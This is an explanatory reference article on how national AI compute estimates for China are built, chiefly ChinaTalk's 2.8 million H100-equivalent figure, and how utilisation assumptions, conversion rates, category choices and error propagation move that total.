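# Uncertainty in national AI compute estimates: how utilisation, conversion factors and category choices move the total

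## What a national AI compute estimate counts

A national AI compute estimate is a figure for how much AI computing hardware a country has or can use. ("Compute" means computing power.) Governments and researchers want the figure because the amount of hardware limits which AI systems a country's companies can build and how many people those systems can serve. Few countries publish one, so analysts build it from sales reports, news stories, customs records and a fair amount of guessing.

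The best-known recent estimates are for China. The newsletter ChinaTalk published two on consecutive days in April 2026. Aqib Zakaria counted chips in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and Nick Corvino counted the work that the chips do in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Both arrived at about 2.8 million chips of a standard size.

### The hardware and its unit

AI chips, also called AI accelerators or (loosely) GPUs, are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. They handle both training, which sets an AI model's internal numbers by running large amounts of data through it, and inference, which runs the finished model to get an answer. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that inference usually takes more over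 a system's lifetime, because it happens every time someone uses the system. Analysts often measure inference in tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.

A chip's peak operations per second is the number of arithmetic steps it could do in a second under ideal conditions, according to its specification sheet. Chips differ so much on this measure that a simple count means little. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. "8-bit" is a compact number format that AI companies now use widely, and "dense" means that the rating excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979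 trillion such operations per second.

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s and converts them to 223,658 H100 equivalents, so each H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The last digits of these totals are not meaningful. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk used, sometimes leaves its figures unrounded because they add up slightly more accurately that way, and it warns against reading them as precise.

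Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) changes countries' estimated shares. A Taiwanese news report on an Epoch study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), put China at about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by computing power, partly because China relies on weaker chips. The H100e measure is also flawed because it ignores memory and software.

### Acquired, installed, running, usable

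Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's companies have bought chips worth 100,000 H100e, of which 80,000 are installed in data centres and 40,000 are busy on average. The companies also rent 30,000 H100e from data centres abroad. Someone could defend putting the country's compute at 100,000 (bought), 80,000 (installed), 40,000 (in use) or 130,000 (bought plus rented), and published estimates do mix these quantities up.

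The number of chips acquired is the figure closest to the sales records, but it exceeds the number in service. Chip sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer may be a firm that assembles servers and ships them on. Installing the finished cluster and switching it on can then take weeks or months. Neither ChinaTalk's chip count nor Epoch's sales data subtracts failed chips, but Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the total because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the stock.

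The installed base is all the chips set up for use, whether or not they are running. Running compute is the average number of H100-equivalents at work at any moment. It is always smaller than the installed base because people send fewer requests at night, operators hold capacity back for busy periods, and a training cluster may sit idle between runs. ChinaTalk's workload count uses two percentages to relate chip counts to running compute. Inference utilisation is the share of deployed inference chips that are processing requests at a given moment. Whole-fleet utilisation is the share of all chips ever acquired, including those still in transit, that are doing any work, and it is much lower.

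The compute a country's companies can use is a separate quantity, because companies can rent chips and use chips located abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) tracks use separately from ownership. Chinese firms also rent chips, partly from data centres in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's ownership data lists these chips under the cloud company, so its total for China excludes them, while ChinaTalk's chip count includes them, at roughly a million H100e. The OECD lets each government decide whether compute counts as "domestic" when it is foreign-owned or located abroad.

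### Why nobody can look the number up

The OECD's blueprint concluded in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute. Many users of AI compute also lack data on their own capacity. In a survey for the same work, 27% of respondents measured their AI compute capacity, while 31% neither measured it nor had the tools to do so.

China comes closest to having an official figure. Its industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The figure measures total rated speed rather than the number of chips. The announcement doesn't specify the chip models or the number format, though CGTN (2026) gave the March total in a 16-bit format. The head of China's National Institute of Data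 Development gave a total about a tenth higher for the same date, at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

The United States publishes no national total. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards. Those companies have little reason to volunteer the numbers. Chip sellers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, and AI developers rarely disclose which ones they have. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would answer.

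Estimates based on public data are also incomplete. The OECD now queries the public interfaces of seven cloud providers to see which chips they offer in which places, but the providers do not reveal quantities, so a site with eight H100s looks the same as one with eight thousand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound. Customs records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as a possible sign of smuggling.

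### Who uses the estimates

Export control is the most pressing use of these estimates. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and officials cannot tell how well the restrictions work without some idea of how much compute China has despite them. In November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, issued a rule targeting the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad (BIS, 2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That unit multiplies a chip's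 peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit width of the number format. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, as calculated for this reference from the H100's rating. Nobody can yet estimate with confidence whether the rule takes away a little of China's compute or a third of it.

Governments also need the figure to plan infrastructure. The OECD wrote its blueprint because many countries had adopted national AI strategies without checking whether they had the hardware to carry them out. China sets its targets in the same official unit it uses to report capacity. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) gives a target about four and a half times the ministry's June 2026 total.

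### Two routes to a total

A supply-side estimate counts chips, including idle ones, but misses any that leave no records. For China, ChinaTalk adds up four sources: chips that Chinese firms bought legally from abroad, chips that smugglers brought in, chips that Chinese companies made, and chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. To estimate legal purchases, Epoch AI starts from what Nvidia has said about its revenue from China and from the chips it designed for that market. Evidence of smuggling comes from court cases and press reports. Epoch has also tried customs data, since nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

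To make a demand-side estimate, an analyst lists what people use AI for, estimates the size of each use, and calculates how many chips it would keep busy. China's data agency put national use at 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, a customer that uses a trillion tokens a year would keep about 143 H100e running around the clock, according to a calculation made for this reference. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which is ChinaTalk's central assumption, serving that customer requires about 260 installed H100e. This method requires a utilisation figure but no access to sales records, and ChinaTalk calls it less precise than counting chips.

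### Medians, intervals and simulations

Estimates of this sort usually give a middle value, normally the median, and a range around it. The author thinks the true value is as likely to be above the median as below it. A 90% interval is a range the author thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that it lies above the range and a 5% chance that it lies below. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of the interval is about 2.4 times the median, and the median is about 2.3 times the bottom, so the interval is nearly symmetric in ratio even though it extends further above the median than below. Intervals like this are common when the author is unsure by a factor ("maybe double, maybe half") rather than by a fixed number of chips.

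Most of these intervals come from Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose an analyst believes that smugglers moved between 100 and 300 shipments, each with 500 to 1,500 chips (these numbers are invented). A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the two and records the total. It repeats this many thousands of times, then sorts the totals. The middle total is the median, and cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% interval.

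ChinaTalk ran this simulation 200,000 times for chips smuggled in 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with an interval from 176,000 to 565,000. Repeating the simulation only works out what the analyst's ranges imply. It adds no knowledge about smuggling, and the ranges can change quickly. News of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median by 30%, from 240,000.

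### Three kinds of uncertainty

Two analysts' totals may differ for reasons that call for different remedies. The simplest reason is uncertainty about an input. For example, utilisation across the whole fleet in China might be 10% or 30%, and nobody outside the country has measured it. Because there is a true value, better data would narrow the range.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the analyst has added and multiplied the right things. ChinaTalk admits that a workload count always has "a category you didn't think of". A simulation varies only the inputs its author included, so it cannot reveal a missing category, and its 90% interval will usually be too narrow. An analyst can account for some omissions by adding another uncertain input. ChinaTalk's chip count, for example, includes a multiplier for rented compute that nobody has discovered yet, though the size of that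 multiplier is still a judgement.

Disagreement about what to count can move the total as much as uncertainty can, but it is a difference in definition. If one analyst includes chips that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia and another leaves them out, both can be right about every chip, and more research will not reconcile their totals. Analysts have to state which question they are answering. A reader who compares the two totals without checking this will mistake the difference for a dispute about facts.

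## Counting workloads: how one estimate for China reached 2.8 million chips

Nick Corvino gives the steps of his demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk in words, but they fit on one line:

N = (I/u + T) / f

N is the total stock of chips, in H100e. I is the average number running inference at any moment, which Corvino puts at 237,000, and u is inference utilisation, 55%. T is a pool of 128,000 H100e for training, and f is whole-fleet utilisation, 20%.

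If 237,000 H100e are busy and that is 55% of the inference chips in service, the total in service is about 431,000. Adding the training pool gives roughly 558,000, which Corvino calls the minimum installed base, meaning the fewest chips that could do the work he has listed. He then assumes that this minimum is only a fifth of all the chips China has acquired, which brings the estimate to 2.8 million.

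An error in I changes the total more than an equal error in T. The formula divides running inference twice, so each H100e of it adds about nine to the total, while the training pool is divided once, so each H100e in it adds five (calculated for this reference from the formula). If Corvino overlooked a use of AI that keeps 10,000 H100e busy with inference, his total is about 90,000 too low.

### The inference list

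The article's text gives figures for four groups of uses, which together make up just over half of the 237,000. The shares and the last row of this table are calculations for this reference.

| Use | Running H100e | Share of inference | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using models through an API | 50,000 | 21% | OpenAI's customer counts, then judgement |
| Surveillance, military-related and industrial AI | 45,000 | 19% | Judgement |
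| Recommendation algorithms | 30,000 | 13% | Judgement |
| Casual users of chatbots and AI features | 1,000 | 0.4% | A count of users, then judgement |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users, video generation and foreign users of Chinese services | 111,000 | 47% | The remainder |

Casual users are the group with the best head count. CNNIC, the Chinese body that publishes statistics on internet use, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025. Corvino treats this as a ceiling because it includes anyone who has used an AI feature even once. He assumes 175–240 million regular users and perhaps 300 million casual ones, who might ask for a quick translation or use an AI photo filter. Assuming about 1,000 tokens a day each, he estimates that the whole casual group occupies about 1,000 H100e.

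That last step doesn't match the rest of his article. At the rate he uses for companies, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the casual users would need about 15,600 H100e, and the national total would rise by about 130,000 (calculated for this reference). He must have used a rate about sixteen times higher for casual users. That could be reasonable, since a quick translation can run on a much smaller model, but he does not explain the change. The higher rate also affects his claim that one company using a trillion tokens a year needs more compute than tens of millions of casual users, because such a company uses only as many tokens as about 2.7 million of them.

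Recommendation algorithms choose what to show next on apps such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Taobao. Their workload drops little overnight. Corvino assigns them 30,000 H100e but notes that much of this work runs on specialised chips, or on small chips close to the user, rather than on anything like an H100. It is therefore unclear how much of it belongs in a count of H100-equivalents.

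Corvino is least confident in his figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-related and industrial systems. China has 600–700 million cameras, and recognising the same person across many of them may take data-centre chips even when a small processor in the camera does the first detection. If all 45,000 H100e went to cameras, each would serve about 14,000 of them (calculated for this reference). Nobody outside the Chinese government can easily say whether that is too many or too few. There is almost no public information about military use. Corvino thinks that if he is wildly wrong about anything on the list, it is probably surveillance, the military or recommendations.

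The remaining categories have also drawn doubts. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk noticed that the article's chart shows Chinese users using a third more compute for science than for video generation, and asked whether the same was true in the United States.

### How the enterprise figure came about

An API is the interface through which a company's own software sends requests to a model. API use is the largest inference category, and Corvino explains its derivation most fully, so it shows what the data can support.

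The data come from the American company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), nearly 200 organisations had processed more than 1 trillion tokens through its API, and more than 9,000 had processed more than 10 billion. Corvino assigns every organisation the minimum for its group and treats the result as a year's use. The intermediate steps, reconstructed for this reference, are:

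- 200 organisations × 1 trillion tokens = 200 trillion
- 9,000 organisations × 10 billion tokens = 90 trillion
- 290 trillion tokens ÷ 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour = 362.5 million H100e-hours
- 362.5 million H100e-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 41,000 H100e

Corvino calls this a floor for American enterprise use. It is a shaky one. OpenAI gives the tokens that each organisation has processed so far, with no period attached, so some may have taken longer than a year to reach the threshold. Its customers are also spread around the world. Both points would make the American figure lower. On the other side, many organisations must have used far more than the minimum for their group. (The 200 largest customers also appear among the 9,000, but counting them twice adds less than 1%.)

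OpenAI's total traffic suggests that the minimums are the bigger problem. OpenAI (2025) reported at its developer conference that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour, that would occupy 450,000 H100e, eleven times his floor. *The next phase of enterprise AI*, by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), reported that the traffic had passed 15 billion tokens a minute by April 2026, which would occupy 1.1 million H100e (both conversions calculated for this reference). The traffic includes start-ups and individual developers, so it should exceed the enterprise figure, though probably not elevenfold. Either the floor leaves out most of the tokens or an H100e handles far more than 0.8 million an hour, or both.

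From 41,000 onwards, the estimate is mostly judgement. Corvino adds Microsoft, which has 15 million paid seats, as well as Anthropic, Google and the systems that companies run for themselves. He sizes these essentially by a "vibe" of how well each is doing compared with OpenAI. He then puts China at about 40% of the American total, which gives 50,000. The article never states the American total, but it must be about 125,000 (calculated for this reference), so the additions make up roughly two-thirds of it.

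The 40% is also a judgement. Corvino argues that Chinese companies have built AI less deeply into their software than American ones, automate fewer tasks with it and use fewer tokens each. The only Chinese figure he gives is that Alibaba Cloud's AI platform reportedly had 300,000 enterprise customers in 2024. Without knowing how many tokens those customers used, we can't tell from this figure whether Chinese use is 20% or 60% of the American level.

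Corvino says the Chinese figure could be from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e. If the American total is 125,000, that is 16% to 56% of the American total (calculated for this reference). The range extends further below 50,000 than above it, so he seems to worry more about having guessed too high. OpenAI's traffic, converted at his own rate, suggests that he guessed too low.

Corvino attaches no probability to the range. He might be 90% sure that the true figure lies inside it, or only 60% sure, or he might mean it as the outer limits of what he can imagine. Anyone who uses the range in a Monte Carlo simulation has to assume one of these readings.

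### A national token count that does not fit

Corvino reached the 237,000 figure by adding up categories one at a time. The official national count for March 2026, 140 trillion tokens a day, is far larger than his list of categories would suggest. It was 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024 (China Daily, 2026).

A reader commented on ChinaTalk that 140 trillion tokens a day would imply 7.3 million H100e. The arithmetic is right if each H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, but the problem is worse than the comment suggests. The 7.3 million would be only the chips running at any moment, and it is about 31 times Corvino's figure for all inference. Applying the rest of his formula gives a Chinese stock of 67 million H100e (calculated for this reference). Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world, which Corvino cites, was 20 million.

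So the official count and the rate of 0.8 million can't both be right for the same kind of token. For 237,000 H100e to process 140 trillion tokens a day, each would have to handle about 25 million an hour (calculated for this reference), with no capacity left for cameras and recommendations, which language-model tokens do not measure. The official count may consist mostly of tokens that take very little compute to process. The one national total available doesn't support Corvino's figure of 237,000, but it doesn't show that the figure is too low either.

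### The training pool

Training happens in bursts, so the number of chips busy at a given moment is a poor measure of it. Corvino instead estimates the chip-hours China uses for training in a year and divides by the hours one training chip can supply in that time.

He starts with a figure published by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours, on a cluster of 2,048 chips in less than two months. ChinaTalk's chip count treats one H800 as one H100e, so the hours need no conversion.

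Corvino multiplies the figure by 1.5, which makes about 4.2 million hours. He believes that Chinese companies understate their computing because a low number makes them look efficient and because American export controls give them a reason to hide how many chips they need. Those motives are plausible, but he has no measurement of the understatement. DeepSeek says that its figure leaves out earlier research and small experiments, but Corvino allows for those separately, so the 1.5 is based only on his suspicion that the figure is understated.

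He then scales up from one model to the whole country. He counts five large developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), each training several leading models a year, with extra compute for failed attempts and later refinement. He adds ten middle-sized developers, five state or military-related ones, and models for video, images and self-driving car simulation. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year, equal to 71 runs the size of DeepSeek V3 after the adjustment (calculated for this reference).

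Corvino also mentions adding about 50 million hours for research. His wording is unclear about whether the 298 million hours already include these, but they probably do, because 298 million alone produces his final figure. If the research hours were additional, the pool would be about 149,000 and the national total 2.9 million (calculated for this reference).

To estimate the hours per chip, he assumes a training cluster is active for four months of the year and runs at 80% utilisation during that time. Four months is 2,920 hours, and 80% of that is 2,336. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives roughly 128,000 H100e.

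The assumption that clusters train for four months a year affects the total as much as the list of developers does. If clusters trained for eight months a year, half as many chips could do the same work, and the national total would fall by about 320,000 (calculated for this reference). Corvino gives no source for the four months. He says that operators may switch a training cluster to inference between runs. The estimate counts any chips used this way twice, once in the 128,000 and again among the 431,000 that serve users.

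According to Corvino, training needs China's best hardware, such as H800s and smuggled chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. China could therefore have plenty of compute to serve users but too little to train its next leading models.

### From 558,000 to 2.8 million

The workloads account for 558,000 H100e. The last division adds the other 2.2 million, four-fifths of the total. Corvino found no workloads for these chips, but he includes them because he believes most of China's fleet is idle at any given moment.

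He argues that China has been buying chips so fast that many are not yet in service, and that others sit idle between training runs or are held in reserve. He takes 10–30% as a plausible range for whole-fleet utilisation and 20% as his central value, based on conversations and the range others have proposed. The 55% and the 2,336 hours already account for some of this idleness, so the last division may count it twice.

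At 10% whole-fleet utilisation the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Corvino calls the sensitivity "dire" and says that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000. That is the average across the whole range, and the effect is much larger at low utilisation. Going from 10% to 11% removes about 500,000 H100e, moving one point either way from 20% changes the total by about 140,000, and going from 29% to 30% removes only 64,000 (calculated for this reference).

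The results from 1.9 to 5.6 million come from changing one input while keeping the other three at their central values. They are not a 90% interval. Corvino also gives ranges for inference utilisation (40–70%) and enterprise use, but he does not calculate their effect on the total. He gives no range for the training pool.

He is open about most of this, and names utilisation as the most important input and a contested one. He is also unsure how much AI Chinese companies use, how much compute surveillance and recommendations need, how good that compute must be, and which uses he missed. The companion article on ChinaTalk expresses confidence in the two totals only to within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Later that month, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gave the pair as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". A reader who saw the figures there first could easily mistake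 the small gap between two central estimates for the full uncertainty.

Corvino also used the formula to project China's stock at the end of 2026. He multiplied running inference by two, five and ten, held training constant, and got about 5, 11 and 22 million H100e, though he doubted the highest figure. Token use has since grown faster than he can have expected. China passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, about 3.6 times the March figure, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). If running inference had grown at the same rate, the formula would put China's stock at 8.3 million H100e in June (calculated for this reference). China is very unlikely to have added 5.5 million in three months, which is more than a quarter of what Epoch AI had counted in the whole world. It is more likely that existing chips were busier by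 June or that the average token took less work, and in either case the April values of 20% and 0.8 million no longer held.

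## How errors combine in sums, products and divisions

ChinaTalk's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e allows only for doubt about whole-fleet utilisation. Nick Corvino's figures for enterprise use and inference utilisation could be wrong at the same time. To find the range of the total, an analyst has to know how errors pass through each operation in the formula. The rules come from the science of measurement, and the people who compile national greenhouse gas inventories apply them to a very similar problem. (Results below for Corvino's formula are calculations for this reference from his published inputs, unless the text credits them to ChinaTalk.)

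### Adding uncertain numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one source supplied 300,000 chips, give or take 60,000, and another supplied 400,000, give or take 80,000. The total of 700,000 would be off by 140,000 only if both errors were that large and went the same way. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, they often partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 100,000, the square root of 60,000² + 80,000². Statisticians call this adding in quadrature:

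s(total) = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008), published by a committee of international measurement bodies, sets out the rule. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a 90% interval reaches 1.64 standard deviations either side of the middle, so s is half the interval's width divided by 1.64. The rule for combining errors is exact for the standard deviations of unrelated quantities, but only approximate for 90% intervals if the errors are lopsided.

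Because the rule squares each error, the largest one accounts for most of the combined error. An error of 80,000 combined with one of 10,000 comes to about 80,600, so eliminating the smaller one would barely reduce the total.

Errors that share a cause do not cancel like this. For two inputs the full rule is:

s(total)² = s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the last term vanishes and the errors add in quadrature. At 1 they add directly, and below 0 they offset each other. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. When the ten are connected in series, their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts them all in the same direction. Adding in quadrature would wrongly give 0.32 ohm.

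### Categories that share an error

Corvino's figure for running inference is a sum of categories, so its uncertainty also depends on whether the errors are independent. To illustrate, we can keep the four groups that he sizes individually, split the remaining 111,000 H100e equally among four more, and assume that each of the eight is uncertain by 50%. If the errors are independent, the sum is uncertain by about 19%, or 46,000 running H100e. If they are fully correlated, it is uncertain by 50%, or 118,500. After the divisions by utilisation, these become errors of 420,000 and 1.1 million in the national total.

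Even a modest correlation between errors removes most of the benefit of cancelling. If the errors in every pair of categories have a correlation of 0.2, the sum is uncertain by 28%, rising to 38% at a correlation of 0.5.

Errors in different categories are likely to be correlated because the categories share a conversion rate. Corvino converts tokens into chips at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. If the true rate is 1.6 million, his estimate for every category that uses this rate is double what it should be, even if his token count is right. Suppose each category's 50% error consists of a 30% error of its own and a 40% error in the shared rate (30² + 40² = 50²). In the sum, the separate errors shrink to about 12%, but the shared error stays at 40%, for a combined error of 42%.

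This also means that an analyst can make an estimate look more precise just by cutting it into more categories. With independent errors, the percentage uncertainty of the sum falls each time, even though nobody has learned anything new. The shared part of the error doesn't fall at all. (Corvino's figures for surveillance and recommendations don't use the token rate, so their errors may have less in common with the rest.)

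Compilers of greenhouse gas inventories have met the same problem. In *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the guidelines from the UN's climate science panel (IPCC), Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) warn that subcategories can be highly correlated when they share data or parameters. They recommend merging fully correlated categories before combining the errors. For a compute estimate, that would mean adding up the tokens first, then dividing the total by the shared rate.

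Correlation can also reduce the uncertainty in a total. If an analyst trusts a national token count and only divides it among uses, any tokens wrongly assigned to chatbots may be missing from enterprise use, and the two errors then cancel in the sum. Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006) advise in *Uncertainties*, the earlier version of the IPCC chapter, that dependence between inputs matters only if it is strong and the total is sensitive to both of them. They cite a case in which treating emission factors from one data source as dependent made no difference to the overall uncertainty. When the correlation is unknown, they suggest, among other options, calculating the result twice, once with independent errors and once with fully correlated ones.

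### Multiplying and dividing

In a product, the percentage uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a company has 1,000 servers, give or take 10%, with 8 chips each, give or take 10%, the number of chips is uncertain by about 14%, the square root of 10² + 10². JCGM gives the same rule for division, since dividing by a number that is 10% too high makes the result about 10% too low.

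Frey and colleagues consider the percentage rule reasonably accurate only when each standard deviation is below roughly 30% of the mean, and they say that it is "not applicable to division". Corvino's range for whole-fleet utilisation, 10–30%, is 20% plus or minus half, so the rule would put the total at 2.8 million plus or minus half, or 1.4 to 4.2 million. Dividing by 30% and by 10% gives 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the rule's range is too low at both ends.

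Logarithms solve this. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm of a quotient is their difference, so on a log scale multiplication and division turn into addition and subtraction, for which quadrature works at any size of error. An error on this scale is a factor. A quantity whose logarithm follows the normal curve is called lognormal, and it can never be negative. If its 90% interval runs from "low" to "high", its standard deviation on the log scale is:

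s = ln(high / low) / 3.29

(3.29 is twice 1.64, with less rounding.)

Epoch AI's estimate of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2024 is a good test because it is a quotient that Epoch simulated in full. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides Anthropic's rate of spending on cloud compute, $3.58 billion a year (90% interval $2.73–4.47 billion), by the price of an H100e-hour, $1.95 ($1.51–2.52), and by the hours in a year. The log standard deviations of spending and price are 0.150 and 0.156, which combine to 0.216. That gives an interval from 146,000 to 298,000 H100e around the median of 209,000 (calculated for this reference). Epoch's simulation gave almost the same interval, 145,000 to 298,000, so this simple calculation can replace the simulation for a plain quotient.

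### Three ranges through one formula

Corvino's formula is nearly a plain quotient, except that it adds a training pool halfway through. The log rule still works well if each input's error is first multiplied by its elasticity, the percentage change in the total when that input rises by 1%:

s(total)² ≈ (e₁ × s₁)² + (e₂ × s₂)² + (e₃ × s₃)²

Each term, divided by the sum, is that input's share of the log variance, which measures how much of the total's uncertainty it supplies.

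| Input | Corvino's range | Total at each end, others held (million H100e) | Elasticity | Log standard deviation | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-fleet utilisation | 10–30% | 5.6 to 1.9 | −1 | 0.33 | 84% |
| Inference utilisation | 40–70% | 3.6 to 2.3 | −0.77 | 0.17 | 13% |
| Enterprise use | 20,000–70,000 H100e | 2.5 to 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 3% |

Enterprise use has the widest relative range of the three, with a top 3.5 times its bottom, but it has little effect on the total. Each running H100e adds about 9.1 H100e to the total, so the full range of 50,000 changes it by about 450,000. Enterprise use is 21% of running inference, and inference makes up 77% of the minimum installed base, so a 1% error in enterprise use changes the total by only 0.16%. Inference utilisation affects everything except the training pool, so its elasticity is −0.77, while whole-fleet utilisation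 divides every part of the total, including the training pool.

With all three inputs uncertain, the total has a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 5.1 million H100e. If an exact measurement showed whole-fleet utilisation to be 20%, the interval would shrink to 2.2–3.5 million. If instead the exact token bills of every company in China confirmed the figure of 50,000 for enterprise use, the interval would still be about 1.5 to 5.0 million. For estimating this total, the effort Corvino put into enterprise use would have been more useful if applied to utilisation.

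The interval of 1.5–5.1 million rests on assumptions that Corvino did not make:

- each of his ranges is a 90% interval
- each input is lognormal, with his central value as its median and the ratio between the ends of his range as its width
- the three errors are independent
- every other number in the formula is exactly right

The first assumption matters for only one of the ranges. If Corvino is just 60% sure that enterprise use lies between 20,000 and 70,000, the interval for the total barely changes, to 1.5–5.2 million. If he is just 60% sure that whole-fleet utilisation lies between 10% and 30%, the interval widens to 0.9–8.4 million. European Environment Agency guidance on emission inventories cites an exercise in which varying one parameter's uncertainty range over a factor of three made no significant difference to the overall result, and it advises that rough ranges are good enough.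 A rough range is good enough for enterprise use here, but not for whole-fleet utilisation, which supplies 84% of the variance.

The errors are also probably not independent. A country with higher inference utilisation will tend to have higher whole-fleet utilisation. The calculation divides by both, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. With a correlation of 1 between them, the interval widens to 1.3–6.0 million. But if Chinese companies use more AI than Corvino thinks, utilisation and running inference are probably both higher than he thinks. Higher utilisation lowers the total and more running inference raises it, so the errors partly cancel. Nobody has data on the size of either correlation.

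### Why dividing by a share is lopsided

Within the whole-fleet range, going from 20% down to 10% adds 2.8 million H100e to the total. Going from 20% up to 30% removes 0.9 million, about a third as much for a change of the same size.

The total is 558,000 divided by the share f, so a small change in f moves the total by about 558,000 / f² times that change, in the opposite direction. Halving f doubles the total and quadruples its sensitivity to small changes in f.

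ChinaTalk's average of 186,000 H100e per percentage point equals the actual slope only at a utilisation of 17.3%. If utilisation falls from Corvino's central value of 20% to 15%, the average gives a rise of 930,000 H100e in the total, which is correct by coincidence. If utilisation rises from 20% to 25%, it gives a fall of the same size, but the total actually falls by 560,000. Dividing again with the new utilisation is safer than using any figure per point.

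The lopsidedness also raises the mean above the median. If every whole-fleet utilisation between 10% and 30% is equally likely, the median total is still 2.8 million, but the mean is 3.1 million, because the lowest utilisations produce very large totals. Two analysts who run a simulation with identical assumptions will therefore differ by 10% if one reports the mean and the other the median.

### The centre depends on the distribution

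Corvino's central value for whole-fleet utilisation is 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. A lognormal distribution whose 90% interval runs exactly from 10% to 30% has a median of 17.3%, the square root of 10 × 30, because it is symmetric on a log scale. Fitting all three of Corvino's ranges this way moves the median total from 2.8 to 3.2 million and the interval to 1.8–5.8 million. The shares of the variance hardly change, at 85% for whole-fleet utilisation, 13% for inference utilisation and 2% for enterprise use.

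A third analyst might estimate how many chips China owns for each one in use. At a utilisation of 10–30%, that number is between 3.3 and 10. The midpoint, 6.7, is equivalent to a utilisation of 15% and gives a total of 3.7 million.

The same range, "10 to 30%", gives a central estimate of 2.8, 3.2 or 3.7 million, depending on whether the analyst takes the midpoint of the share, of its logarithm or of its inverse. All three are defensible. ChinaTalk's two totals differ by far less than the choice of midpoint changes one of them, so their closeness is less impressive than it looks.

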